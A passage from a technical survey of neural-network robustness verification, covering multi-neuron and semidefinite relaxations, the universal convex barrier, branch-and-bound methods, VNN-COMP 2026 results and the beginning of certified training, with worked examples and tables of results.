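Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both methods on seven networks, using the first 1,000 test images and leaving out those the network misclassified. The 6×100 to 9×200 networks are fully connected MNIST networks, named by layers and neurons per layer. They and the smaller MNIST convolutional network had no robustness training. ConvBig was trained with DiffAI, which trains networks to be easier to certify, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained against PGD attacks. The table shows how many images each method certified. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, and no sound verifier can certify more than that.

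| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
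| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

The triangle LP column comes from solving a linear program for every neuron's interval, so it gives the most that methods subject to the 2019 barrier can certify. OptC2V certifies more on every network, and more than twice as many on 6×100. The gain is small on the two networks with robustness training, where the triangle LP was closer to the attack limit.

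FastC2V is perhaps the more useful result. It uses one well-chosen line per neuron instead of all three sides of the triangle, yet it certifies more images than the triangle LP on every network except ConvBig, and takes much less time. On the 9×200 network it averaged 57 seconds per image, compared with 2,825 for the triangle LP, 3,451 for OptC2V and 5.6 for DeepPoly.

OptC2V took 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as the triangle LP on six of the networks. On ConvBig it took 4.1 times as long, which is outside the range in the paper's text. For the linear programs, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set small values in the convolutional networks to zero to avoid numerical problems, so those proofs may strictly apply to slightly different networks.

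A large gap remains. On 9×200, OptC2V certifies 528 images and the attack fails on 911, which leaves 383 undecided.

### Several neurons at once

Multi-neuron relaxations take a group of neurons in the same layer and enclose all their possible inputs and outputs in one convex region. kPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for groups of up to k unstable neurons.

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the two ReLU inputs in the running example. Their separate intervals allow both to be 2 at the same time. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so one more backward pass, on the sum, shows that z1 + z2 is at most 2. The sum of the two ReLU outputs is the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. None of these can exceed 2, so the joint relaxation gives the exact bound of 2.

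Adding the limits on z1 − z2 restores the diamond of possible input pairs that IBP replaces with a square. The smallest convex region over this diamond satisfies

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1.

Two separate triangles give only y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1. The difference matters when another part of the network subtracts x1. The true maximum of s(x) − x1 is 1, and the joint relaxation proves this, while the triangles give an upper bound of 2. Relaxing each neuron separately over its input box also gives 2, because it allows y1 = y2 = 1 at x = (0, 0).

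For other networks, relaxing a single neuron over its inputs works better. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

This network has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly has no other neuron to group it with. It therefore uses the ordinary triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. But ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2 on this box, which gives the exact bound of 1.

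The computation needed for multi-neuron relaxations grows quickly with group size. A group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of on and off, and its joint region has 2k dimensions. There are also many possible groups, since 100 unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. PRIMA, a later verifier by Müller and colleagues, approximates the joint regions instead of computing them exactly.

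The kPoly figures in the table come from the kPoly paper. kPoly certifies more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks, but fewer than OptC2V on five. Its reported average times range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes and are not directly comparable with the other times. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining kPoly with OptC2V, since kPoly uses links between neurons in the same layer and OptC2V ignores these links.

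### Choosing a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by relaxing only two or three neurons together and bounding the others with ordinary lines. They choose the neurons to relax together with a score adapted from branch and bound, where verifiers already estimate which neurons' relaxation errors loosen the bounds most.

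Each inequality for a chosen group adds or subtracts the neurons' outputs, after subtracting a multiple of each neuron's input from its output. The coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, and at least two must be nonzero, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The remaining task is to find the smallest constant that makes each inequality true.

In the running example, one such inequality is

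(y1 − z1/2) + (y2 − z2/2) ≤ t.

The left side equals y1 + y2 − x1. To find t, consider the four ways in which the two neurons can be on or off:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Left side |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | x1 |
| On | Off | x2 |
| Off | On | −x2 |
| Off | Off | −x1 |

None of these exceeds 1, so t = 1 is valid, and the result is again y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1. In larger networks, the verifier can't find the maximum in each case by inspection, so it computes an upper bound for each and uses the largest. This is sound even if some of the cases can't occur.

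Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, a complete verifier. They used it only for the first round of bounds, because repeating it during the search would have taken too long, and used DeepPoly afterwards. They compared it with using DeepPoly from the start and with a version that groups nearly all unstable neurons. The table gives the number of MNIST queries that Marabou settled, as safe or unsafe, within 14,100 seconds. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.)

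| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Partial | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The overall gain of 49 per cent depends heavily on the 8×100 network, which accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. The last four networks were tested on variations of a single image, with ε between 0.02 and 0.08. The version that groups nearly all neurons is the paper's own, not kPoly or PRIMA, so its poor result is weak evidence about those verifiers. That version solved all 36 queries on the bilinear network, where the partial method solved 29, but it took almost two hours per query on average.

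### Turning products into inner products

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU that includes a product of variables. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, write y = ReLU(z) as

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = y·z.

A ReLU with input z and output y can be described exactly by the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The equation holds only if y is 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used semidefinite relaxations to certify robustness in 2018. Later work used this description of the ReLU to bound the probability that a random input leads to an unsafe output.

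The relaxation replaces every variable with a vector and every product with an inner product. The number 1 becomes a fixed unit vector e, so a variable with vector v has the value e·v. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, with its numbers written as multiples of e, so the relaxed maximum is a sound upper bound. The inner products form a positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues), and maximising a linear function over such matrices is a convex problem.

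In the running example, x1 and x2 become vectors of length at most 1, because their squares are at most 1. The ReLU equations become

|y1|² = y1·(x1 + x2) and |y2|² = y2·(x1 − x2).

Let p = y1 + y2 and q = y1 − y2. Adding the two equations and doubling the result gives

|p|² + |q|² = 2p·x1 + 2q·x2.

Completing the squares turns this into

|p − x1|² + |q − x2|² = |x1|² + |x2|² ≤ 2.

So p − x1 has length at most √2. The network's output is e·p = e·x1 + e·(p − x1), which is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This certifies that the output stays below the threshold of 2.5.

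This bound is the best these constraints can give, because a relaxed solution attains it. Let x1 = e, let x2 be a unit vector perpendicular to e, and take p = (1 + √2)e and q = x2. All the constraints hold. In this solution x2 has the value 0 but the square 1, which no number can have. It behaves like a quantity that is equally often 1 and −1, and the ReLU equations hold only on average. Adding the triangle constraints doesn't improve the bound either, since they allow each neuron a value of up to 1.5 and its value in this solution is about 1.21. The constraint y1 ≤ 1 + x2 would rule this solution out.

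Similar calculations for the other two functions give √2 and (1 + √2)/2. The upper bounds compare as follows:

| Function | True maximum | Triangle | One neuron over its box | Joint group | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| s(x) − x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |

The semidefinite relaxation is never exact here, but it improves on the triangle every time, which neither of the other two does.

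Its drawback is the size of the matrix, which holds about n² inner products for n neurons. The solver's running time grows roughly as n³, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about eight times as long. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), even the best solvers with hardware acceleration are impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

### Semidefinite bounds inside a backward pass

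Chiu and colleagues derive a formula from the semidefinite relaxation and add it to ordinary linear bound propagation. Their method is for ℓ2 perturbations, where the adversary may choose any point in a ball of Euclidean radius ρ around the original input. Standard methods choose each neuron's bounding lines as if the inputs filled the smallest box containing this ball. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

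A layer of n ReLUs whose inputs lie in a Euclidean ball of radius ρ around zero shows the effect. The sum of their outputs is at most √n·ρ, reached when every input is ρ/√n. Each input lies between −ρ and ρ, so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(xi) ≤ xi/2 + ρ/2. Summing these bounds over the layer gives a constant term of n·ρ/2. But ReLU(xi) − xi/2 equals |xi|/2, and the absolute values sum to at most √n·ρ over the ball, so a constant of √n·ρ/2 is enough.

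For n = 100 and ρ = 1, the linear part contributes at most 5 in either case. The standard constant of 50 gives a total bound of 55, while the new constant of 5 gives an exact total bound of 10.

The general formula works for any slopes and any centre. It has one extra parameter per layer, which the verifier optimises together with the slopes, whereas the full semidefinite relaxation has n² parameters per layer. Chiu and colleagues prove that the improvement can reach a factor of √n, as it does for the constant in this example. They also prove that the new constant is essentially the best possible when the ball is centred at zero.

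They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, which is too large for traditional semidefinite methods:

| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (cutting planes) | 6.0% |
| Product of layer Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the existing bound-propagation methods took up to 289. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, takes almost no time. It still does far better than the bound-propagation methods, so most of their shortfall comes from how they handle the ℓ2 ball. The fairer measure of what SDP-CROWN adds is therefore its improvement over the Lipschitz method, from 47.5 to 63.5 per cent. The result doesn't carry over to ℓ∞ perturbations, where the input set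 is already a box.

### A barrier for all of them

The joint relaxation was exact on the running example, which has one hidden layer. Baader, Müller and colleagues showed that it is always exact for such networks if the groups of neurons are large enough. Mao and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not extend to deeper networks, even if the relaxation treats all neurons in a layer together and encloses their values in the smallest convex region.

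Their proof constructs a network on which the error is at least T, for any chosen T:

1. The input t lies between −1 and 1, and the first hidden layer computes u1 = ReLU(t + 1) and u2 = ReLU(t). As t increases, the point (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1).
2. Any convex region that contains this bent path also contains the midpoint of its ends, (1, 0.5), which no input produces.
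3. The rest of the network computes 2T·|u1 − 1| + 2T·|u2 − 0.5|, using four ReLUs. This is 0 at (1, 0.5) but never less than T on the path.

The true minimum is T, but the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Constraints on later layers can't exclude the false point, because in a layer-by-layer relaxation they must hold for every point the earlier constraints allow.

One could try to avoid this by relaxing several consecutive layers together. If the relaxation covers all the layers at once, it is exact. But Mao and colleagues show that covering any fixed share below 100 per cent is not enough, because one can insert identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the two halves of the network. For example, the network above has five layers, counting affine and ReLU steps separately. Adding 55 identity layers brings the total to 60, so a relaxation that covers 90 per cent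 of the layers covers 54 at a time. No 54 consecutive layers include parts of both halves, so the relaxation still allows the false point.

Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. For any fixed relaxation of this kind and any error threshold, the error exceeds the threshold on some ReLU network. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and formalise their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system.

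A large absolute error means little by itself, since multiplying the output by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the computed output range is wider than the true one by an arbitrarily large factor.

Unlike the hardness results for verification, the barrier holds even if P = NP, and it applies even to relaxations that would take far too long to compute. But the network depends on the relaxation, so the theorem doesn't identify a single network on which all relaxations fail. It also doesn't show how large the error is on trained networks.

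The theorem covers relaxations made of linear constraints on consecutive layers. Its proof doesn't directly apply to semidefinite relaxations, because these can include products of neurons in distant layers. However, the hardness of approximating a network's maximum still limits any semidefinite relaxation that runs in polynomial time.

### Exact bounds for a suitable network

The error depends on how a network computes its function, as it did for IBP. Mao and colleagues prove that for every continuous piecewise linear function on a convex polytope (a bounded region with flat sides), there is a ReLU network that computes the function and whose multi-neuron bounds are exact.

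To construct it, take any ReLU network for the function, with output y, and let m and n be its true minimum and maximum. Then append layers that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This equals y whenever y lies between m and n, so the function doesn't change. The difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m for every y. Because this condition is linear in their outputs, it also holds throughout the smallest convex region containing their possible outputs. The relaxation therefore gives exactly m and n as its bounds, however loose its earlier bounds were. As with the capped network in the discussion of IBP, building the network requires already knowing m and n.

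Mao and colleagues present this as something that single-neuron relaxations can't do. They cite the result of Baader, Müller and colleagues that no network for max(x1, x2) on the unit square has exact triangle bounds. For a single fixed box, that can't be right. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2))

equals max(x1, x2) on the unit square, and even IBP gives its exact range, [0, 1]. The impossibility result can hold only if the bounds must also be exact on every smaller box, whereas the clipping construction works for one input set chosen in advance.

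The simpler network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) does show a difference. Its output is a linear function of x1, x2 and the ReLU's output, so relaxing the neuron over both inputs gives exact bounds on every box. Mao and colleagues extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs by nesting, relaxing only one neuron per layer this way. They call the relaxation multi-neuron because it links a neuron to the other values in its layer, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the same inequalities as single-neuron.

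No fixed relaxation of this kind is exact on every network, so Mao and colleagues recommend using multi-neuron bounds within a search that splits the problem into cases.

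## Branch and bound: from one-sided bounds to a full decision

A relaxation that is too loose for a whole query may be tight enough for each part of it. Branch and bound splits the query into cases, bounds each one, and splits a case further if its bound is still too weak. Any of the relaxations described so far can provide the bounds.

### Splitting the running example

To decide whether a network's output can exceed a threshold c, a typical verifier works as follows:

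1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, the network is unsafe.
2. Compute an upper bound for the whole query. If it is at most c, the network is safe.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the query into one case where the neuron is on (its input is at least 0) and one where it is off (its input is at most 0).
4. Bound both cases and drop any whose bound is at most c.
5. Return to step 3 with one of the remaining cases. If none remains, the network is safe.

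The two cases together cover the whole perturbation set, so proving both proves the original query. Each case is easier to bound because the chosen ReLU is linear in it and needs no relaxation.

Take c = 2.2 in the running example. The true maximum is 2, so the network is safe, but neither the triangle bound of 3 nor the semidefinite bound of 2.41 can prove it. Splitting on the first neuron and then the second gives these triangle bounds:

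| Case | Upper bound as a function of the input | Largest value on the box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| First neuron off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First neuron on | 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 3 |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Both on | 2·x1 | 2 |

The first split proves one case and leaves the other with a bound of 3. That bound comes from the input (1, 1), where the triangle relaxation allows the second neuron to output 1 although its true output is 0. Splitting on the second neuron removes this error. The search ends with three cases, each with a bound of 2, which proves the query.

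Computing the bounds can also yield candidate counterexamples during the search. With the first neuron off, the bound of 2 comes from the input (1, −1). The network's actual output there is also 2, so this input would be a counterexample for c = 1.5.

A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. In the running example, it needs four splits to prove c = 2.2 if it repeatedly halves the range of x1 and recomputes the triangles, but only two if it splits neurons. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bounds very little.

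### Completeness and timeouts

Each split on a neuron removes one unstable ReLU, so a query that starts with n unstable neurons has none left after any n splits. The network is then affine on that case, and a linear program finds its exact maximum there. If the maximum exceeds c, the solution is a real counterexample; otherwise the case is proved. With exact arithmetic, the search therefore ends with a correct answer.

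Branch and bound may have to examine up to 2^n cases for n unstable neurons, which is about 10^15 when n is 50. The hardness results still apply, and the method is practical only because good bounds often prove a case long before all its neurons are fixed.

If time runs out with even one case undecided, the verifier must return "unknown", because that case could contain a counterexample. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the time limit, even for a complete verifier. The largest bound among all cases is still sound for the whole query, but it may not have improved. In the running example, it is still 3 after the first split, although half the work is done.

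### Adding the split conditions to bound propagation

The argument for completeness depends on the final linear program including the conditions that define the case. Ordinary linear bound propagation leaves out these conditions. It replaces each split ReLU with the correct line, but still maximises over the whole input box.

This didn't matter in the running example, but it does for the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x| for x between −1 and 1. Its maximum is 1, so it is safe for c = 1.5. In the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off, x must be at least 0 and the output is 1 − x. Maximizing 1 − x over the whole input range instead gives 2, at x = −1, which is above c. Both neurons are already fixed, so further splitting can't lower this bound, and the verifier never proves the query.

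*Beta-CROWN* solves this problem with Lagrange multipliers. Since x is at least 0 in this case, adding βx to the output for any β ≥ 0 can't lower it at any input in the case. The maximum of

1 − x + βx

over the whole range is therefore a valid upper bound for the case. It equals 1 + |1 − β|, which is 2 for β = 0, 1.5 for β = 0.5 and exactly 1 for β = 1.

In a deeper network, every split neuron has its own multiplier β. To compute an upper bound, the backward pass replaces each ReLU output in a layer with a linear function of its input. It then adds β to the input's coefficient if a split fixes the neuron on, and subtracts β if a split fixes it off, before continuing to the previous layer as in CROWN. The verifier improves the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps.

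The multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose two neurons have the inputs x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. Both can't be on at once, because x would have to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5. Giving both conditions the same multiplier adds

β(x − 0.5) + β(−x − 0.5) = −β

to the output. A large enough β brings the bound below any threshold, so the verifier can drop the empty case.

Earlier complete verifiers often handled split conditions by solving a linear program for each case. β-CROWN has the same optimum as this linear program when both use the same intervals for the hidden neurons, but it runs on graphics processors. The β-CROWN paper reports that it made branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster on CIFAR-10 benchmarks. Even when stopped early, it certified more images than a semidefinite method, in about a thousandth of the time.

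### Cutting planes

Splitting fixes neurons one at a time, while a cutting plane restricts combinations of them. For each unstable neuron, the variable a is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A relaxation also allows a to be a fraction such as 0.5. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that excludes some of these fractional solutions without excluding any real counterexample.

GCP-CROWN, from 2022, adds cutting planes to bound propagation and gives each one a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does with split conditions. It can take the inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for problems with whole-number variables. BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from cases that the search has already proved. Suppose the verifier proves a case in which neuron 3 is off, neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, and the proof also works without the condition on neuron 3. Then no counterexample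 has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, so

a1 ≤ a2

holds for every counterexample. The verifier can use this inequality in the cases where neuron 3 is on, and doesn't have to repeat the proof there.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with β-CROWN and with its own method, clipping. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the upper limit the paper lists for each benchmark.

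| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| OVAL22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

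The cutting planes of BICCOS add 4 to 17 percentage points on the first three benchmarks, but at most 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which use larger networks. Clipping helps more on those two. The 17-point gain on OVAL22 comes from five more proofs out of 30 queries.

### Clipping the input region

Bound propagation produces a linear function of the input for every bound it computes. Most verifiers use this function only to compute a numerical bound. Zhou and colleagues also use it to discard parts of the input region.

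Ehlers' argument for the threshold 2.5 in the running example worked the same way. For c = 2.2, a counterexample would need x1 > 0.2. Shrinking the box in this way three times gives triangle bounds of 2.57, 2.23 and 2.02. The last bound is below 2.2, so it proves the query without any split.

Zhou and colleagues replace Ehlers' linear programs with formulas that take far less computation. To find the new limit on one input, they set every other input to the value that makes the condition easiest to meet, then solve for that input. They call this relaxed clipping. It works with output bounds, as above, and with the conditions from neuron splits.

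Some conditions can't shrink the box. The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 still allows each input to take any value between −1 and 1. But it does limit combinations of inputs. If a later neuron's upper bound is 2·x1 + x2, the box alone allows 3, while the condition allows only 1, because

2·x1 + x2 = x1 + (x1 + x2) ≤ x1.

Complete clipping uses conditions in this way to tighten the intervals of individual neurons. With one condition, there is one multiplier, and sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients gives its exact best value. With several conditions, the method optimises one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds in the reported test, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi at similar accuracy.

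β-CROWN could optimise the intervals of hidden neurons in every subproblem, but this takes so much computation that implementations usually compute them once, before the first split. Clipping makes it practical to tighten these intervals after splits.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by splitting inputs. LSNC concerns the stability of neural controllers, ACAS Xu is the set of aircraft networks, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems.

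| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 96 per cent of the cases on LSNC but saves only 27 per cent of the time, because each case takes longer. On NN4Sys it halves the number of cases and still makes the verifier much slower. The number of proofs barely changes, rising by one on ACAS Xu and not at all on the others. (Zhou and colleagues mark the times without clipping as results from the 2024 competition, so hardware may explain some of the difference.)

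The benefit is clearer on three harder control problems with a time limit of three days. On the largest, involving a flying quadrotor, the verifier did not finish without clipping or with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it proved the property in 29 hours, after about 1.5 billion cases.

### Choosing what to split

A poor split can leave both cases as hard as the original and so double the remaining work. The best split would minimise the size of the whole search, but finding it would take longer than the search itself. Verifiers therefore estimate how useful each possible split would be.

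BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses quantities that the verifier already has to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to two successive splits, but only for the first few levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most cases.

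Their score rewards splits that help both cases. One version counts how many unstable neurons become fixed in each case, a and b, and computes

a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one case and one neuron in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The first split would leave nearly all the work still to do in the case where only one neuron is fixed.

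In α,β-CROWN, lookahead sped up proofs that needed branch and bound by 15 to 24 per cent on average compared with FSB, and solved two more queries across six benchmarks. The results for Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, vary more. Combining lookahead with BaBSR raised the number of solved queries on the NAP benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. This 57 per cent gain is the paper's headline result, but it looks fragile, because changing one lookahead setting from 5 to 4 or 6 lowered the number to 36, while a setting of 10 gave 45. On four MNIST networks with 500 queries each, the change ranged from 3 fewer solved queries to 11 more.

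Lookahead also adds computation that easy queries don't need. It increased the time for one NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but reduced the time for a hard NN4Sys query from 538 to 66 seconds.

Few-pixel changes call for a different kind of split, because the main difficulty is the number of possible pixel sets. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* can specify some of the changed pixels and leave the others free. For example, it can specify two pixels and let any three others change. Proving this case for each of the 306,936 possible pairs covers every set of five. It can also group cases and bound them together, and it samples cases beforehand to estimate which plan will be fastest. For changes of up to five pixels, it verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9 per cent on convolutional ones,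 compared with 42.5 and 61.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs many of these tools on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track had six more with 245 queries.

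A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, scores 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total in the regular track is 2,400. A negative total on a benchmark counts as 0.

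These are the results of the top five tools and of SuperSimple, which came ninth. The column for unsolved queries includes wrong answers.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 736 | 94 |
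| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,382 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN proved 59 per cent of the queries, refuted 35 per cent and left 6 per cent unsolved. It also won the extended track, again ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

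Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a query. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Some of the difference may arise because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN also uses other techniques.

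α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsolved, 190 of them from five image-classification benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, which uses networks trained for certification, accounts for 22. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries. Network size alone doesn't explain which queries are hard. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 on vision transformers with about 70,000.

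The penalty for wrong answers decided third place. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT returned 963 correct answers and 86 that the organisers counted as wrong, so it scored 0 there. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and taken third place overall, just ahead of PyRAT.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won the year before, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The two years' total scores aren't comparable because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its fall to fourth place doesn't mean that it got worse.

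Counts of proofs on individual benchmarks show more about progress. Zhou and colleagues list some from the 2024 competition, and the benchmarks with the same names in 2026 had these results:

| Benchmark | Tool | Proofs in 2024 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 138 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | NNV | 70 | 130 |
| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN | 194 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | PyRAT | 53 | 163 |
| CIFAR-100 | PyRAT | 68 | 88 |
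| TinyImageNet | PyRAT | 49 | 75 |

α,β-CROWN had little left to gain on the first two benchmarks, while the other tools were catching up. The queries may not be identical in both years. Hardware may also have helped PyRAT, which ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026.

The "proved" column counts claims that nobody refuted, which is weaker than a proof. If tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and a false "robust" answer loses points only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "robust" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet it received full marks on two benchmarks, where it gave 79 such answers in total.

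ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 vision-transformer queries as proved and received no penalty. Its results lowered α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5. They may be correct, since no tool found a counterexample. But on the CIFAR-100 benchmark ACT proved only 35 queries, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, so its lead on the transformers needs an independent check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to submit checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

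## Training networks that can be certified

The verifiers described so far check a network that has already been trained. Li and colleagues point out that for an ordinary trained network, these verifiers tend either to run for a long time or to return bounds too loose to prove anything. Certified training changes the network by including a verifier's bound in the training loss, so that the weights move towards values for which the bound can prove robustness.

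### A loss built from the margin bound

Ideally, robust training would minimise the highest loss that any point in the perturbation set X can cause. Finding that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, usually PGD, and this can be too low. Certified training uses a number that can be too high:

1. For each rival class i, compute a lower bound mi on the margin over X, usually with IBP.
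2. Compute the loss ln(1 + Σ e^(−mi)), where the sum runs over the rival classes.
3. Change the weights by a small step that lowers this loss.

The formula is the usual cross-entropy loss with lower bounds in place of the margins. Cross-entropy rises when a margin falls, so the formula gives an upper bound on the loss. If this upper bound is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every mi is positive and the training image is certified.

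A variant of the running example shows what this loss does to a network. Let the rival's score be

ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2),

where training can change w, and let the correct class have a constant score of 2.5. With w = 1 this is the original network. For every w between 0 and 1 the rival's true maximum is 2, so the true worst-case margin is always 0.5. The interval bound on the rival's score is 2 + 2w and the triangle bound is 2 + w.

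| w | True margin | Interval bound on margin (loss) | Triangle bound on margin (loss) |
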